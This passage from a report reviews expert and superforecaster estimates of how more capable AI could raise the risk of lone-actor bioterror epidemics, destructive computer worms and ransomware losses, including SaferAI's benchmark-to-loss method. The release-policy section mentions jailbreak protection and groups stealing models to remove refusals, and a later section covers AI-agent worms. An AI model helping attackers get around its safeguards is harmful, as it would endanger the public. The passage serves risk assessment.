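Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, including Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, and paid them $1,000 each for about five hours' work. They read a draft with his reasoning, entered their own ranges for each input, and saw what those ranges implied. They then gave a final judgement, which could differ from the model, and could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone's reasons.

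The median reviewer put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.1% (interval 0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) in the AI scenario. The median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. These medians are a little lower than Righetti's, but reviewers differed so much that some of their ranges didn't overlap. The median range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

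Among the six experts alone, the median risk tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, while median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. These medians may not match any one expert's view, because the median for each question can come from different people. With only six experts, one changed answer can also shift a median substantially.

### Comparing the two estimates

| | What counts | Yearly risk | With more capable AI |
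|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Righetti | One to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | One to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The survey includes attacks by states and organised groups, but Righetti excludes them, along with laboratory accidents. The different death thresholds matter less than they seem to, because about 95% of epidemics in his model kill more than 100,000 people.

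The first two rows imply that lone attackers account for half of the risk from all human causes. That is hard to believe, because no lone attacker is known to have started an epidemic, whereas the disputed 1977 influenza pandemic, if people caused it, probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Subtracting Righetti's figure from the survey's leaves only 0.15% a year for accidents, states and organised groups together, so either the survey's figure looks low or Righetti's looks high. Using the mean of his distribution makes the conflict worse, because 0.4% for lone attackers alone is more than the survey's 0.3% for everyone. The intervals are wide enough for both estimates to be reasonable, but the estimates can't both be accurate to within a factor of two.

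The estimates are not independent either. Righetti co-authored the survey with Williams and colleagues, and he used its answers as evidence for several of his inputs. His five superforecasters had taken part in the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended them for the quality of their answers. All eleven reviewers saw his numbers before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them.

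### The case that the AI contribution is speculative

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the research on two possible dangers: language models that give people information and help them plan, and specialised biological tools that help design new organisms or molecules. They argued that a claim of increased risk needs both a sound account of how AI would cause harm and a reliable way to test it. They considered the existing studies early-stage, often speculative, and limited in method and transparency. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

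Many sceptics think laboratory skill is the main obstacle. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to learn standard procedures, even with supervision, and that much of what they learn is never written down. One of his reviewers wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor". CSET's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that design tools produce digital predictions, which cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes what they describe.

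Others doubt that many people would want to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs are easier to make and aim. An epidemic would also kill the attackers' own supporters. Participants in the 2022 tournament raised the same objection about states, which have many weapons that are easier to control.

A third group of critics doubts the polls. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that about 1,500 experts were invited to take the 2025 survey and 46 (3%) completed it. The organisers had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People who already worry about AI and pandemics are more likely to spend that much time, which would push the median up. The post's figures should be treated with some caution because its description of the 2022 tournament doesn't match the institute's own,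 but a low response to such a long survey is plausible. The post treats a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues as better evidence. In that survey, 13 of the 25 experts invited took part, and they were slightly more worried about natural pathogens than engineered ones.

### Replies to the sceptics

There is less disagreement about the current level of risk than the debate suggests. Righetti also thinks an attack by a lone individual is very unlikely today, and most of his argument concerns AI more capable than the models Peppin and colleagues assessed. Their review predates o3's result on the virology test. That result weakens any argument that relied on AI lacking specialist knowledge, though it doesn't show that AI can help someone in a laboratory.

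Some of the experts Righetti interviewed also questioned the evidence about laboratory skill, because many of the standard case studies date from the 1980s and 1990s and biology has since become easier to learn and do. They added that people vary widely in talent, so the average student's struggles are weak evidence of what the most able can do. A model of rare attackers depends on the abilities of those exceptional people.

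Righetti's model already accounts for motive. At his baseline rates, only about one capable person in 13 million would attempt an attack in a given year. Sceptics could argue for a lower rate, but because the estimate is explicit, they would need to say how much lower. Righetti warns that motives can change quickly. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and publicity about AI and biological weapons might give people the idea of attempting an attack.

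The low response rate is a fair criticism of the 2025 survey, though it applies less to the superforecasters, whom the institute invited for their accuracy and who gave similar answers. One reader of the forum post doubted that a larger poll of virologists would settle the matter, because virologists may be no better than anyone else at judging what AI will be able to do. Published opinion may also be unrepresentative, because people in the field hesitate to state their views openly. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and granted them anonymity so that they would speak candidly.

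Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Laboratory trials can measure how often novices succeed, and tests of DNA suppliers can measure how well screening works, but neither can measure how many people would try. Righetti's estimate of how many STEM graduates would try ranges from 0.003 to 0.3 per million a year. If AI doubles those rates, as he assumes, the yearly risk of an epidemic from this group alone is between 0.07% and 7%.

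Governments may know more than the public record shows. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.

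## How have experts estimated the risk of an AI-enabled computer worm?

Forecasters have slightly more history for worms than for bioterrorism, because of the two destructive worms of 2017. Halstead and Righetti made one estimate of the yearly loss from that history and another from a risk model based on the abilities and motives of different attackers. They also asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to forecast the overall risk directly. Most of the estimates are within a factor of ten of each other, and the direct forecasts suggest that one AI capability would multiply the risk three to five times. But one set of survey answers implies losses so large that Halstead and Righetti rejected it.

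### The capability in question

The forecasts with more capable AI all assume the same hypothetical test result. In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full time for three months, to produce an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one works on more than 10 million computers and gives the attacker extensive control of each, without its user having to click on anything. By default, respondents also assumed that anyone could download the models and that they had no safeguards.

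Halstead and Righetti chose this capability because they think elite exploits are the main obstacle to a destructive worm. The 2017 leak of American hacking tools was a natural experiment, since two states used the tools in worms within about two months. Prices also suggest that such exploits are hard to make. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, which would fall sharply if thousands of lone hackers could supply them. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for a comparable attack on Android phones and received no viable entries.

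The leak is also evidence against this view, because no lone hacker or criminal gang used the tools in a major worm even though they were free to everyone. Halstead and Righetti reply that software updates closed the flaw within about three months, so less skilled attackers may have run out of time. That is plausible, but it means the leak is weak evidence about whether a lone hacker with an elite exploit could do the rest of the work. They put the chance of that at only 8% for a professional working alone for a year. They add that an AI system able to write elite exploits would probably help with the other tasks too.

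### Who answered the survey

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight experts responded, though two of the experts answered a shortened version. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and four experts responded. The questions about attackers' abilities and motives covered three months in the first wave and a year in the second. The direct forecasts of risk come from the first wave.

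The experts were a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach. Some had also commented on drafts of the report. The second wave had only four experts, so one different answer could shift its medians considerably. The experts also disagreed sharply. Some gave states such as North Korea a 1–5% chance of being able to produce an elite exploit, and several others gave more than 50%.

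Respondents read a 16-page version of the report without its probabilities, so that the numbers would not influence their own. But they still read the report's argument for treating exploits as the bottleneck, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence that it is correct. They also could not discuss or revise their answers, which a Delphi survey would have allowed.

Where the evidence was ambiguous, Halstead and Righetti moved several of their own estimates of attackers' abilities roughly into line with their survey, which explains some of the agreement between them and their respondents.

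### Ability times willingness

The model divides attackers into five classes: about a million hobbyists, 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals, 100 to 1,000 organised groups, 10 to 50 states with strong hacking teams, and about five leading powers such as the United States, China and Russia. These counts are rough estimates from the survey.

Each class gets two probabilities for the coming year. Capability is the chance that a member of the class could launch a destructive worm if it wanted to. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would launch one if it could. Their product, p, is the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any class is

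P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

Each bracket is the chance that one class does not attack, so their product is the chance that nobody does. With only two classes, at 10% and 20%, the chance that at least one attacks would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the two would give 30%, because it would double-count years in which both attack. Multiplying P by the damage from a worm gives the expected loss.

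The model counts only the first worm of the year. A major attack might frighten companies into improving their security, or it might inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti did not try to model either reaction.

The table applies the formula to the median answers, assuming no further progress in AI. Each cell shows willingness times capability. Capability is the estimated chance of producing an elite exploit times the estimated chance of completing everything else.

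| Attackers | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyists | 99% × 0% = 0% | 90% × 0% = 0% | 99% × 0% = 0% |
| Lone professionals | 85% × 0.01% = 0.01% | 85% × 0% = 0% | 99% × 0.04% = 0.03% |
| Groups of about ten | 4% × 2% = 0.1% | 60% × 0.05% = 0.03% | 90% × 12.5% = 11% |
| States with about 100 hackers | 4% × 33% = 1.3% | 57% × 15% = 8.5% | 18% × 67% = 12% |
| States with about 1,000 hackers | 3% × 95% = 2.9% | 35% × 92% = 32% | 5% × 94% = 4.7% |
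| At least one attack | 4% | 38% | 26% |

These totals only roughly indicate the model's output, because Halstead and Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the full range of answers. But they show where people disagree. Everyone thinks lone hackers are willing but unable, but the experts' total comes mostly from the leading powers, while the superforecasters' comes mostly from smaller states and organised groups.

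The historical record fits the lower totals better. Counting the two worms of 2017 gives a rate of about 13% a year. If the true chance had been 38% a year, the probability of seeing no such worm from 2018 to 2025 would have been about 2%, compared with about 9% if it had been 26%.

The disagreement is mostly about motive. Criminals can make more money with less risk by attacking chosen victims than by releasing a worm. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 never used it for a major attack, because it had spread so widely that it drew the attention of security researchers around the world. North Korea earned little from WannaCry but has stolen up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. NotPetya harmed Russian companies, and Russia has released no similar worm since. These cases support Halstead and Righetti's low figures for groups and states, although Halstead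 and Righetti say they have low confidence in those figures.

### What the model leaves out

The model multiplies probabilities along a route in which attackers develop their own exploits, and neither of the 2017 worms followed that route. Their makers took the key exploits from a leak, and Halstead and Righetti treat WannaCry as evidence that North Korea could not develop such an exploit itself. The model leaves out attacks that use leaked, stolen or purchased exploits, which may be one reason their medians imply a lower risk than the historical rate.

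The willingness figures also lose information when they approach 100%. If an average of five lone professionals would release a worm given the chance, the probability that at least one would do so is 99%. With an average of 500, it is only slightly higher. But if AI gives each willing person an independent 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of an attack is about 10% with five people, while with 500 an attack is almost certain. The model doesn't distinguish these cases, because it treats everyone in a class as equally capable and doesn't count how many are willing. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

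The damage term is uncertain too. In their chapter on damage, Halstead and Righetti settle on a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm today, but they report using $1 billion to $150 billion in the risk model. If damage follows a log-normal distribution, the median loss is about $39 billion for the first range and $12 billion for the second, a threefold difference.

### What the AI capability adds

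In the model, the hypothetical AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected loss from the first worm. The test result alone does not account for that much. Suppose the chance that lone professionals can produce an elite exploit rises to 25% and nothing else changes. Using the paper's median estimates, the chance of an attack from this class becomes 85% × 25% × 8%, or 1.7%. At $12 billion per worm, that adds about $0.2 billion a year.

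The increase reaches $1 billion or more only if AI also helps with the remaining tasks or helps other attackers. If it removed every other obstacle for lone professionals, their chance of an attack would be 85% × 25%, or 21%, which would add about $2.6 billion a year. Much as in Righetti's epidemic model, a large part of the increase comes from what the forecaster infers from the test result, rather than from what the test would measure.

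Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents directly for the probability of at least one destructive worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Assuming the AI capability, the median expert gave 41%, 3.5 times the baseline of about 12%. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the baseline of about 5%. For comparison, one worm of that size occurred in the 17 years to 2025, a rate of about 6% a year.

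These direct baselines are lower than the model implies. If damage is log-normal with a 90% interval of $1 billion to $150 billion, about 55% of worms cost more than $10 billion. The totals in the table above then imply a yearly chance of such a worm of 21% for experts and 14% for superforecasters, about two and three times their direct answers, respectively. The difference may be partly because the two sets of answers come from different waves, but people also tend to give higher totals when they consider many separate routes to an event.

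Respondents attributed the increase to the large number of moderately skilled hackers and their lack of restraint. Several also expected a "dangerous window of vulnerability" when a new capability first appears, before defenders have made use of it.

### How a 0.1% chance adds billions

The table below lists the estimates of yearly loss. For the forecasts of a single large worm, Halstead and Righetti assumed damage of $10 billion to $100 billion. In those two rows, the figures with the AI capability are the baseline multiplied by 3.5 or 3.

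| Basis of the estimate | Without better AI | With the AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| The two worms of 2017 | About $1 billion | – |
| One worm of at least $10 billion, experts | $2.4 billion | About $8 billion |
| One worm of at least $10 billion, superforecasters | $1.0 billion | About $3 billion |
| All destructive worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| All destructive worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

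The last two rows are anomalous because the baseline totals are at least ten times the historical figure. These rows come from the probabilities respondents gave for different ranges of total damage in 2026.

One reason is the highest band, from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The median superforecaster gave it a probability of 0.1%, and the median expert 0.095%. If a typical loss in this band is its geometric midpoint, about $3.2 trillion, a 0.1% probability adds $3.2 billion a year to the expected loss, about three times the whole historical estimate.

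Using 0.1% instead of 0.01% adds nearly $3 billion a year to the forecast. The forecast also depends on the typical value chosen for the band. Choosing the ordinary average of the band's limits, $5.5 trillion, raises its contribution at 0.1% to $5.5 billion a year.

The highest band accounts for $3.2 billion, only about a third of the superforecasters' total and a fifth of the experts'. The rest must come mostly from the bands just below it. For example, a 1% chance of damage between $100 billion and $1 trillion would add another $3.2 billion. Respondents saw their calculated totals and could change them, and the table shows the figures they confirmed.

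Halstead and Righetti considered whether many smaller worms could make up the difference. They rejected this possibility because they expect worm losses to be heavy-tailed, so they judged the baseline totals implausible.

That judgement is reasonable, but the historical record alone can't support it. If a trillion-dollar worm had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, there would be a 98% chance of not seeing one in 17 years. The damage per infected computer provides a better argument. The most severe scenario from Lloyd's implies about $2,600 per computer, at which $1 trillion of damage would require about 385 million infections, compared with about 73 million in that scenario. At NotPetya's estimated $17,000 per computer, however, 60 million infections would be enough. If damage grows more slowly than infections, as Halstead and Righetti expect, a trillion-dollar worm is very hard to achieve,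 but nobody has measured the cost of an attack anywhere near that size.

The gap also arises partly because the model reports medians, whereas adding up the damage bands gives a mean. With the log-normal damage range above and losses capped at $150 billion, the average worm costs about $29 billion. Multiplying this by the chances of an attack in the first table gives $11 billion a year for experts and $7 billion for superforecasters, not far below the totals that Halstead and Righetti rejected. Using Halstead and Righetti's own 4% chance gives $1.2 billion. The high totals therefore come partly from respondents' belief that states and criminal groups are quite likely to attack, not only from tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

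The relative increase is more reliable than the dollar amounts. With the AI capability, the totals rise by a factor of 4.5 for experts and 3.3 for superforecasters, close to the increases in the chance of a $10 billion worm. If respondents exaggerated the extremes by the same factor with and without the capability, the exaggeration cancels out of the ratio but not the difference, which is $52 billion for experts and $23 billion for superforecasters. A developer or government estimating the harm the capability adds could get anywhere from $1 billion to $50 billion a year, depending on which survey question it uses.

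### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Halstead and Righetti could not estimate the net effect of the new AI capability, so all the model's estimates of added damage leave out any benefit to defenders.

Halstead and Righetti think attackers would probably benefit from AI before defenders do. AI can help people find flaws, write exploits and write repairs faster, but it does less to get users to install those repairs. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install an update. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of common software now do so within two weeks to three months, though they found little recent data. After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners updated more than 92% of the servers within 23 days, but they were responding to an emergency.

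Even when most computers have been updated, a worm can still have many targets. About 400 million computers ran the versions of Windows that WannaCry could attack. If 8% of that many computers had not installed an update, 32 million would still be exposed, about as many as a worm encrypts in the mildest Lloyd's scenario.

Releasing a software update can help attackers because it reveals the flaw being fixed. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, announced in April 2026, produced its first working demonstration of an attack within 31 minutes of an update's release. The result comes from Anthropic, and experts with large computing budgets ran such tests, so it does not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do. But it suggests that delays in installing updates could become more dangerous than they were when attackers needed days or weeks to develop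 an attack.

Over a longer period, defenders have an advantage because they can test software before they sell it. Large companies release a new version of their operating systems about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti expect AI-tested software to start reducing the risk six to twelve months after the tools become available. How far the risk falls depends on how many flaws remain, how much new software companies write, and whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they do, each repair removes a flaw that an attacker could have used. Automation might lead both sides to more of the same flaws, but people using different AI models and instructions might find different ones.

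A technology can favour attack without causing more attacks. Security researchers often define the balance between attack and defence by comparing what a defender spends with the least an attacker must spend to succeed. Suppose AI makes attacks cheaper for a few leading powers that do not want to release a worm, while also helping software companies repair serious flaws. The balance would move towards attack, but the risk of a worm would fall. The survey's condition is worrying mainly because people more willing to use the capability would have it.

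### What different release policies would do

The first wave of the survey compared three ways of releasing a model with this capability. In the first, the default, anyone can download the model and it refuses no requests. In the second, developers keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and protect it against jailbreaks. In the third, four large software companies and three vetted groups of security researchers get an unrestricted version for four months, while the public gets a restricted one. After those four months, anyone can download the unrestricted model.

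The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either alternative would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with the default. But individuals disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Halstead and Righetti conclude that there was no consensus on the best policy.

Respondents expected model refusals to stop mainly hobbyists and lone professionals. More capable groups could find ways around the refusals, or steal the model, remove its restrictions and sell exploits to others. Restrictions can also block security researchers, because their requests can look the same as those from criminals. If AI turns out to help defenders more than attackers, refusing both could raise the risk.

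Several respondents thought four months was too short, given how much software defenders must check. Estimates of updating times support them. Most users would have time to install a repair that defenders find in the first few weeks, but a flaw found in the last month may still be open on many computers when the unrestricted model becomes public. Four months is also shorter than the six to twelve months that tested software would need to start replacing older versions. Anthropic followed a similar policy with Mythos, giving it at first to about 150 vetted organisations, but it did not commit to releasing an unrestricted version afterwards, so its policy is a poor test of the one in the survey.

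Halstead and Righetti do not think any public release has met their condition. However, they say it is hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would meet it. That possibility seemed years away to most respondents.

### Worms that don't need an elite exploit

The forecasts cover only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. Expert reviewers suggested other routes to similar damage, such as combining several weaker exploits, infecting the computers of people who visit a popular website, or using an AI agent to change the worm as it meets new defences. Halstead and Righetti accept that AI might make some of these routes possible before it can produce elite exploits.

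*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) examines worms that use AI agents to adapt. According to Scientific American, the researchers kept their prototype inside an isolated virtual environment. A specialist quoted in the magazine says that earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions, while an AI-powered worm can learn and is not limited to a single weakness.

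A laboratory prototype is weak evidence about how far such a worm would spread among defended computers, and no evidence about how many people would release one. But it weakens the case for using elite exploits as the only warning sign, because a model could fall well short of the survey's condition and still make a different kind of worm easier to build.

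## How are cyber test scores turned into estimates of loss?

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, starts from tests that AI developers already use, whereas the forecasts of AI-enabled worms depended on a hypothetical study. SaferAI's researchers ask experts how much an AI system that could solve a particular test task would help an attacker, then convert the answers into a yearly loss in dollars. They tried this on one step of one attack in March 2025 and on nine complete attacks in December 2025.

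Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of those nine attacks, ransomware against smaller firms. For the other eight, the estimates came from simulated experts, which were copies of a language model told to answer as different kinds of security specialist.

### From a test task to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues describe a six-step method. Researchers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. They then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying the four factors gives the expected yearly loss. In the third step, they set a baseline for each factor.

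The fourth step links each factor to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates.

To link the benchmark to the factor, researchers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick a few of them. For each one, the experts estimate the factor, assuming that task is the hardest AI can solve. Their estimates give a curve that relates test performance to the factor. When a new model comes out, researchers can look up its score on the curve without consulting the experts again.

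The first benchmark SaferAI used was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle has a "first solve time", which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. These times range from a few minutes to about a day. They are a rough measure of difficulty, since some puzzles take a long time only because they are tedious.

### A two-hour trial

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on one step. In its scenario, a crime group has used targeted emails to get into the network of a large American company and must now create malicious software and run it there. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts re-estimated this chance for each of five Cybench tasks, with first solve times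 from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Because the expected loss is a product, raising the probability of this step from 25% to 40% would multiply the loss by 1.6 if nothing else changed, and raising it to 65% would multiply the loss by 2.6.

The upper range comes from very few people. Seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them for misreading what was asked. The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates ended up far apart. For a task that took the fastest team about four hours, three members of one group gave final answers of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two remaining members of the other both gave 33%. One of the first three had answered 40% before the group's discussion. Discussion brought people closer to their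 own group, so seeing only one group's answers would have suggested that the experts largely agreed.

The groups disagreed about how much an AI system that solves these puzzles would help criminals. The first reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from a system that could solve such hard problems. The second thought that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems, so solving isolated ones would help only slightly, and it doubted that many criminals know how to use AI well. As Murray and colleagues acknowledge, testing with more puzzles would not settle this disagreement, because both groups accepted the test results and disagreed only about their relevance.

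The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Experts saw the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

### Nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios from start to finish. They cover phishing by amateurs, data theft with purchased passwords, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large firms, sabotage of regional and large electricity companies, and espionage by a leading state. The attackers range from hobbyists with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top units of national governments.

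The researchers split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 types. They included only steps that the attack needed to succeed, and treated each as either succeeding or failing.

The researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most, often because the tests used multiple-choice questions or had an AI system mark the answers. They kept Cybench and added BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and checked part of the result with one expert.

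Some factors have no test that measures them well. The researchers linked the size of a ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, though they admit the two are probably not closely related. Whether victims pay was one of the questions the human experts disagreed on most. Some thought AI could find more damaging data to threaten victims with, and others thought company policy and professional negotiators would matter far more.

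### Asking the experts

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for the ransomware model, and nine agreed to take part. They used the IDEA protocol, in which discussion is meant to help participants clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and think critically. Any remaining disagreement becomes part of the result, whereas a classic Delphi survey often aims for consensus.

The experts made their estimates in their own time and met once online for a discussion led by superforecasters. Each expert estimated the model's ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. To keep the task manageable, the researchers left out steps with a baseline chance of at least 85%. The workload helps explain why the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios.

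The human experts' answers varied in quality. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the group and width of range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Another expert gave a value about a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

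The simulation accounts for disagreement by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. In a hypothetical attack with two steps, one expert might give each step a 10% chance of success and another might give each 50%. The first expert's answers imply a 1% chance that the attack succeeds and the second's imply 25%, for an average of 13%. Averaging the experts' answers at each step first would give 30% per step and only a 9% chance that the attack succeeds. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves the correlation between them, since someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next.

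### One ransomware path

The human experts worked on a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees. The groups copy the firm's data, encrypt its systems, and demand money to restore the systems and keep the data private. They are "affiliates", meaning that they give a larger criminal organisation a share of the ransom in return for using its ransomware.

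The baseline starts from a rough count of 700 affiliates worldwide. Murray and colleagues assume that about 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, 40% of those attackers both copy and encrypt data, and 29% of that subset get in by exploiting a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten.

They considered three estimates of how many attacks a group attempts per year: 150 based on how long an attack takes, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the income a group would need to stay motivated. They chose 200. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, which is the product of the chances of nine steps, from getting in (60%) to encrypting the data (80%). Each step has at least a 50% chance.

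A successful attack costs the victim an average of $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is the expected ransom payment, based on a 30% chance of paying a ransom that averages $550,000.

The next table compares this baseline with the simulated experts' most likely values for late-2025 AI and for AI that can solve nearly all tasks in both benchmarks. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

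| | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | AI that exhausts both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Yearly loss | $104 million | About $260 million | About $590 million |

Murray and colleagues round the baseline to $102 million. The loss grows about 2.5-fold with the AI of late 2025 and nearly sixfold with the more capable AI, although no single factor more than roughly doubles. A higher chance of success accounts for the largest part of both increases.

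The simulation gives much lower headline values for the same estimates. The most likely yearly loss is $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million with the more capable AI. The $103 million can't be compared with the $102 million baseline to measure how much AI adds, because the baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. For example, multiplying the most likely values of the nine steps gives an 11% chance of success, but the most common result in the simulation is 1.6%. The 90% interval for the yearly loss with late-2025 AI runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion.

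The human experts expected much larger increases for this scenario than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The difference came mostly from estimates of quantities, where the simulated experts gave values up to 70% lower. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. The figures in the right-hand columns of the table are therefore probably lower than the human experts would have estimated, and the same may be true of the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

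### Checking the baseline

In the baseline, each group makes 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success, so it succeeds about 13 times. The records of real criminals that Murray and colleagues collected suggest only three to six victims a year per affiliate. Part of the gap may arise because the modelled groups are larger than the average affiliate, but part may be an error. To get their figure of 350 attempts, Murray and colleagues treated the recorded successes as per person and multiplied them by ten people. Some of those records are per affiliate, and an affiliate may itself be a whole group.

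The total is easier to defend. Ten groups would collect about $21 million a year in ransoms, under 3% of the $813 million that the research company Chainalysis estimates victims worldwide paid in 2024. That share is plausible for such a narrow type of attack. It also means that one scenario covers little of cybercrime, and adding up all nine scenarios would not give a worldwide total.

### Which factors drove the increase

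In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of late 2025 than at the baseline. Expected losses from phishing by amateurs increased the most, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching targets and writing personalized emails. Expected losses were significantly higher still with AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

The seven-out-of-nine result is weak evidence that AI helps attackers in general, because the researchers selected only scenarios in which they expected it to help. The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large firms, are also doubtful. The simulated experts' explanation, that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, is possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which alone lowers the average.

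The method calculates the mean of a quantity from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b as (a + 4m + b)/6. If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 40, the mean is 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 5 and 15 lowers the mean to 10, even though the most likely value has not changed. The same change in three factors would cut the expected loss by more than half.

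None of the four factors mattered most in every scenario. The number of attempts never mattered most in any of them, because the simulated experts thought that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit how often criminals attack. AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but how much it helped with these steps varied widely between scenarios.

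The researchers compared pairs of small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers take on larger ones. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this. AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. For electricity companies, AI increased the number of attackers more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks more for small ones.

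### Would it be better to ask for the total?

One objection, raised on the forum LessWrong, is that multiplying many separate estimates may be less informative than asking experts directly about total damage. The objection has some force because errors compound. If each of the nine steps in the ransomware attack were estimated 10% too high, the estimated chance of success would be 2.4 times its correct value, before any errors in the other three factors. Errors partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low, but experts who overrate AI at one step will probably overrate it at the next.

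Murray and colleagues argue for splitting the estimate because detailed numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Someone who doubts a $100 million loss estimate can't do much with the total alone, but if they know ransomware gangs, they can argue that an estimate of ten groups is too low. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions and think the results are more useful for comparing risks.

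Asking for totals also has problems: the answers in the worm survey were suspiciously high. Nobody has asked the same panel for both a total and its parts in this scenario, so we don't know how far apart the answers would be. Until someone does, the objection is a good reason to distrust the dollar figures, but a weaker reason to abandon the breakdown.

The method estimates average losses, which is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in catastrophes. The interval up to $1.7 billion expresses uncertainty about the yearly average, not a 5% chance of losing that much in a given year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that modelling the tail separately would be better. They leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers get full use of the AI system despite its safeguards. If safeguards kept half of the attackers from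 using it, the added loss would be roughly half as large.

### What a Bayesian network adds

The nine models are also Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend directly on which others. In SaferAI's networks, the benchmark scores are at the top, and arrows lead from them to the number of attackers, the steps of the attack and the damage.

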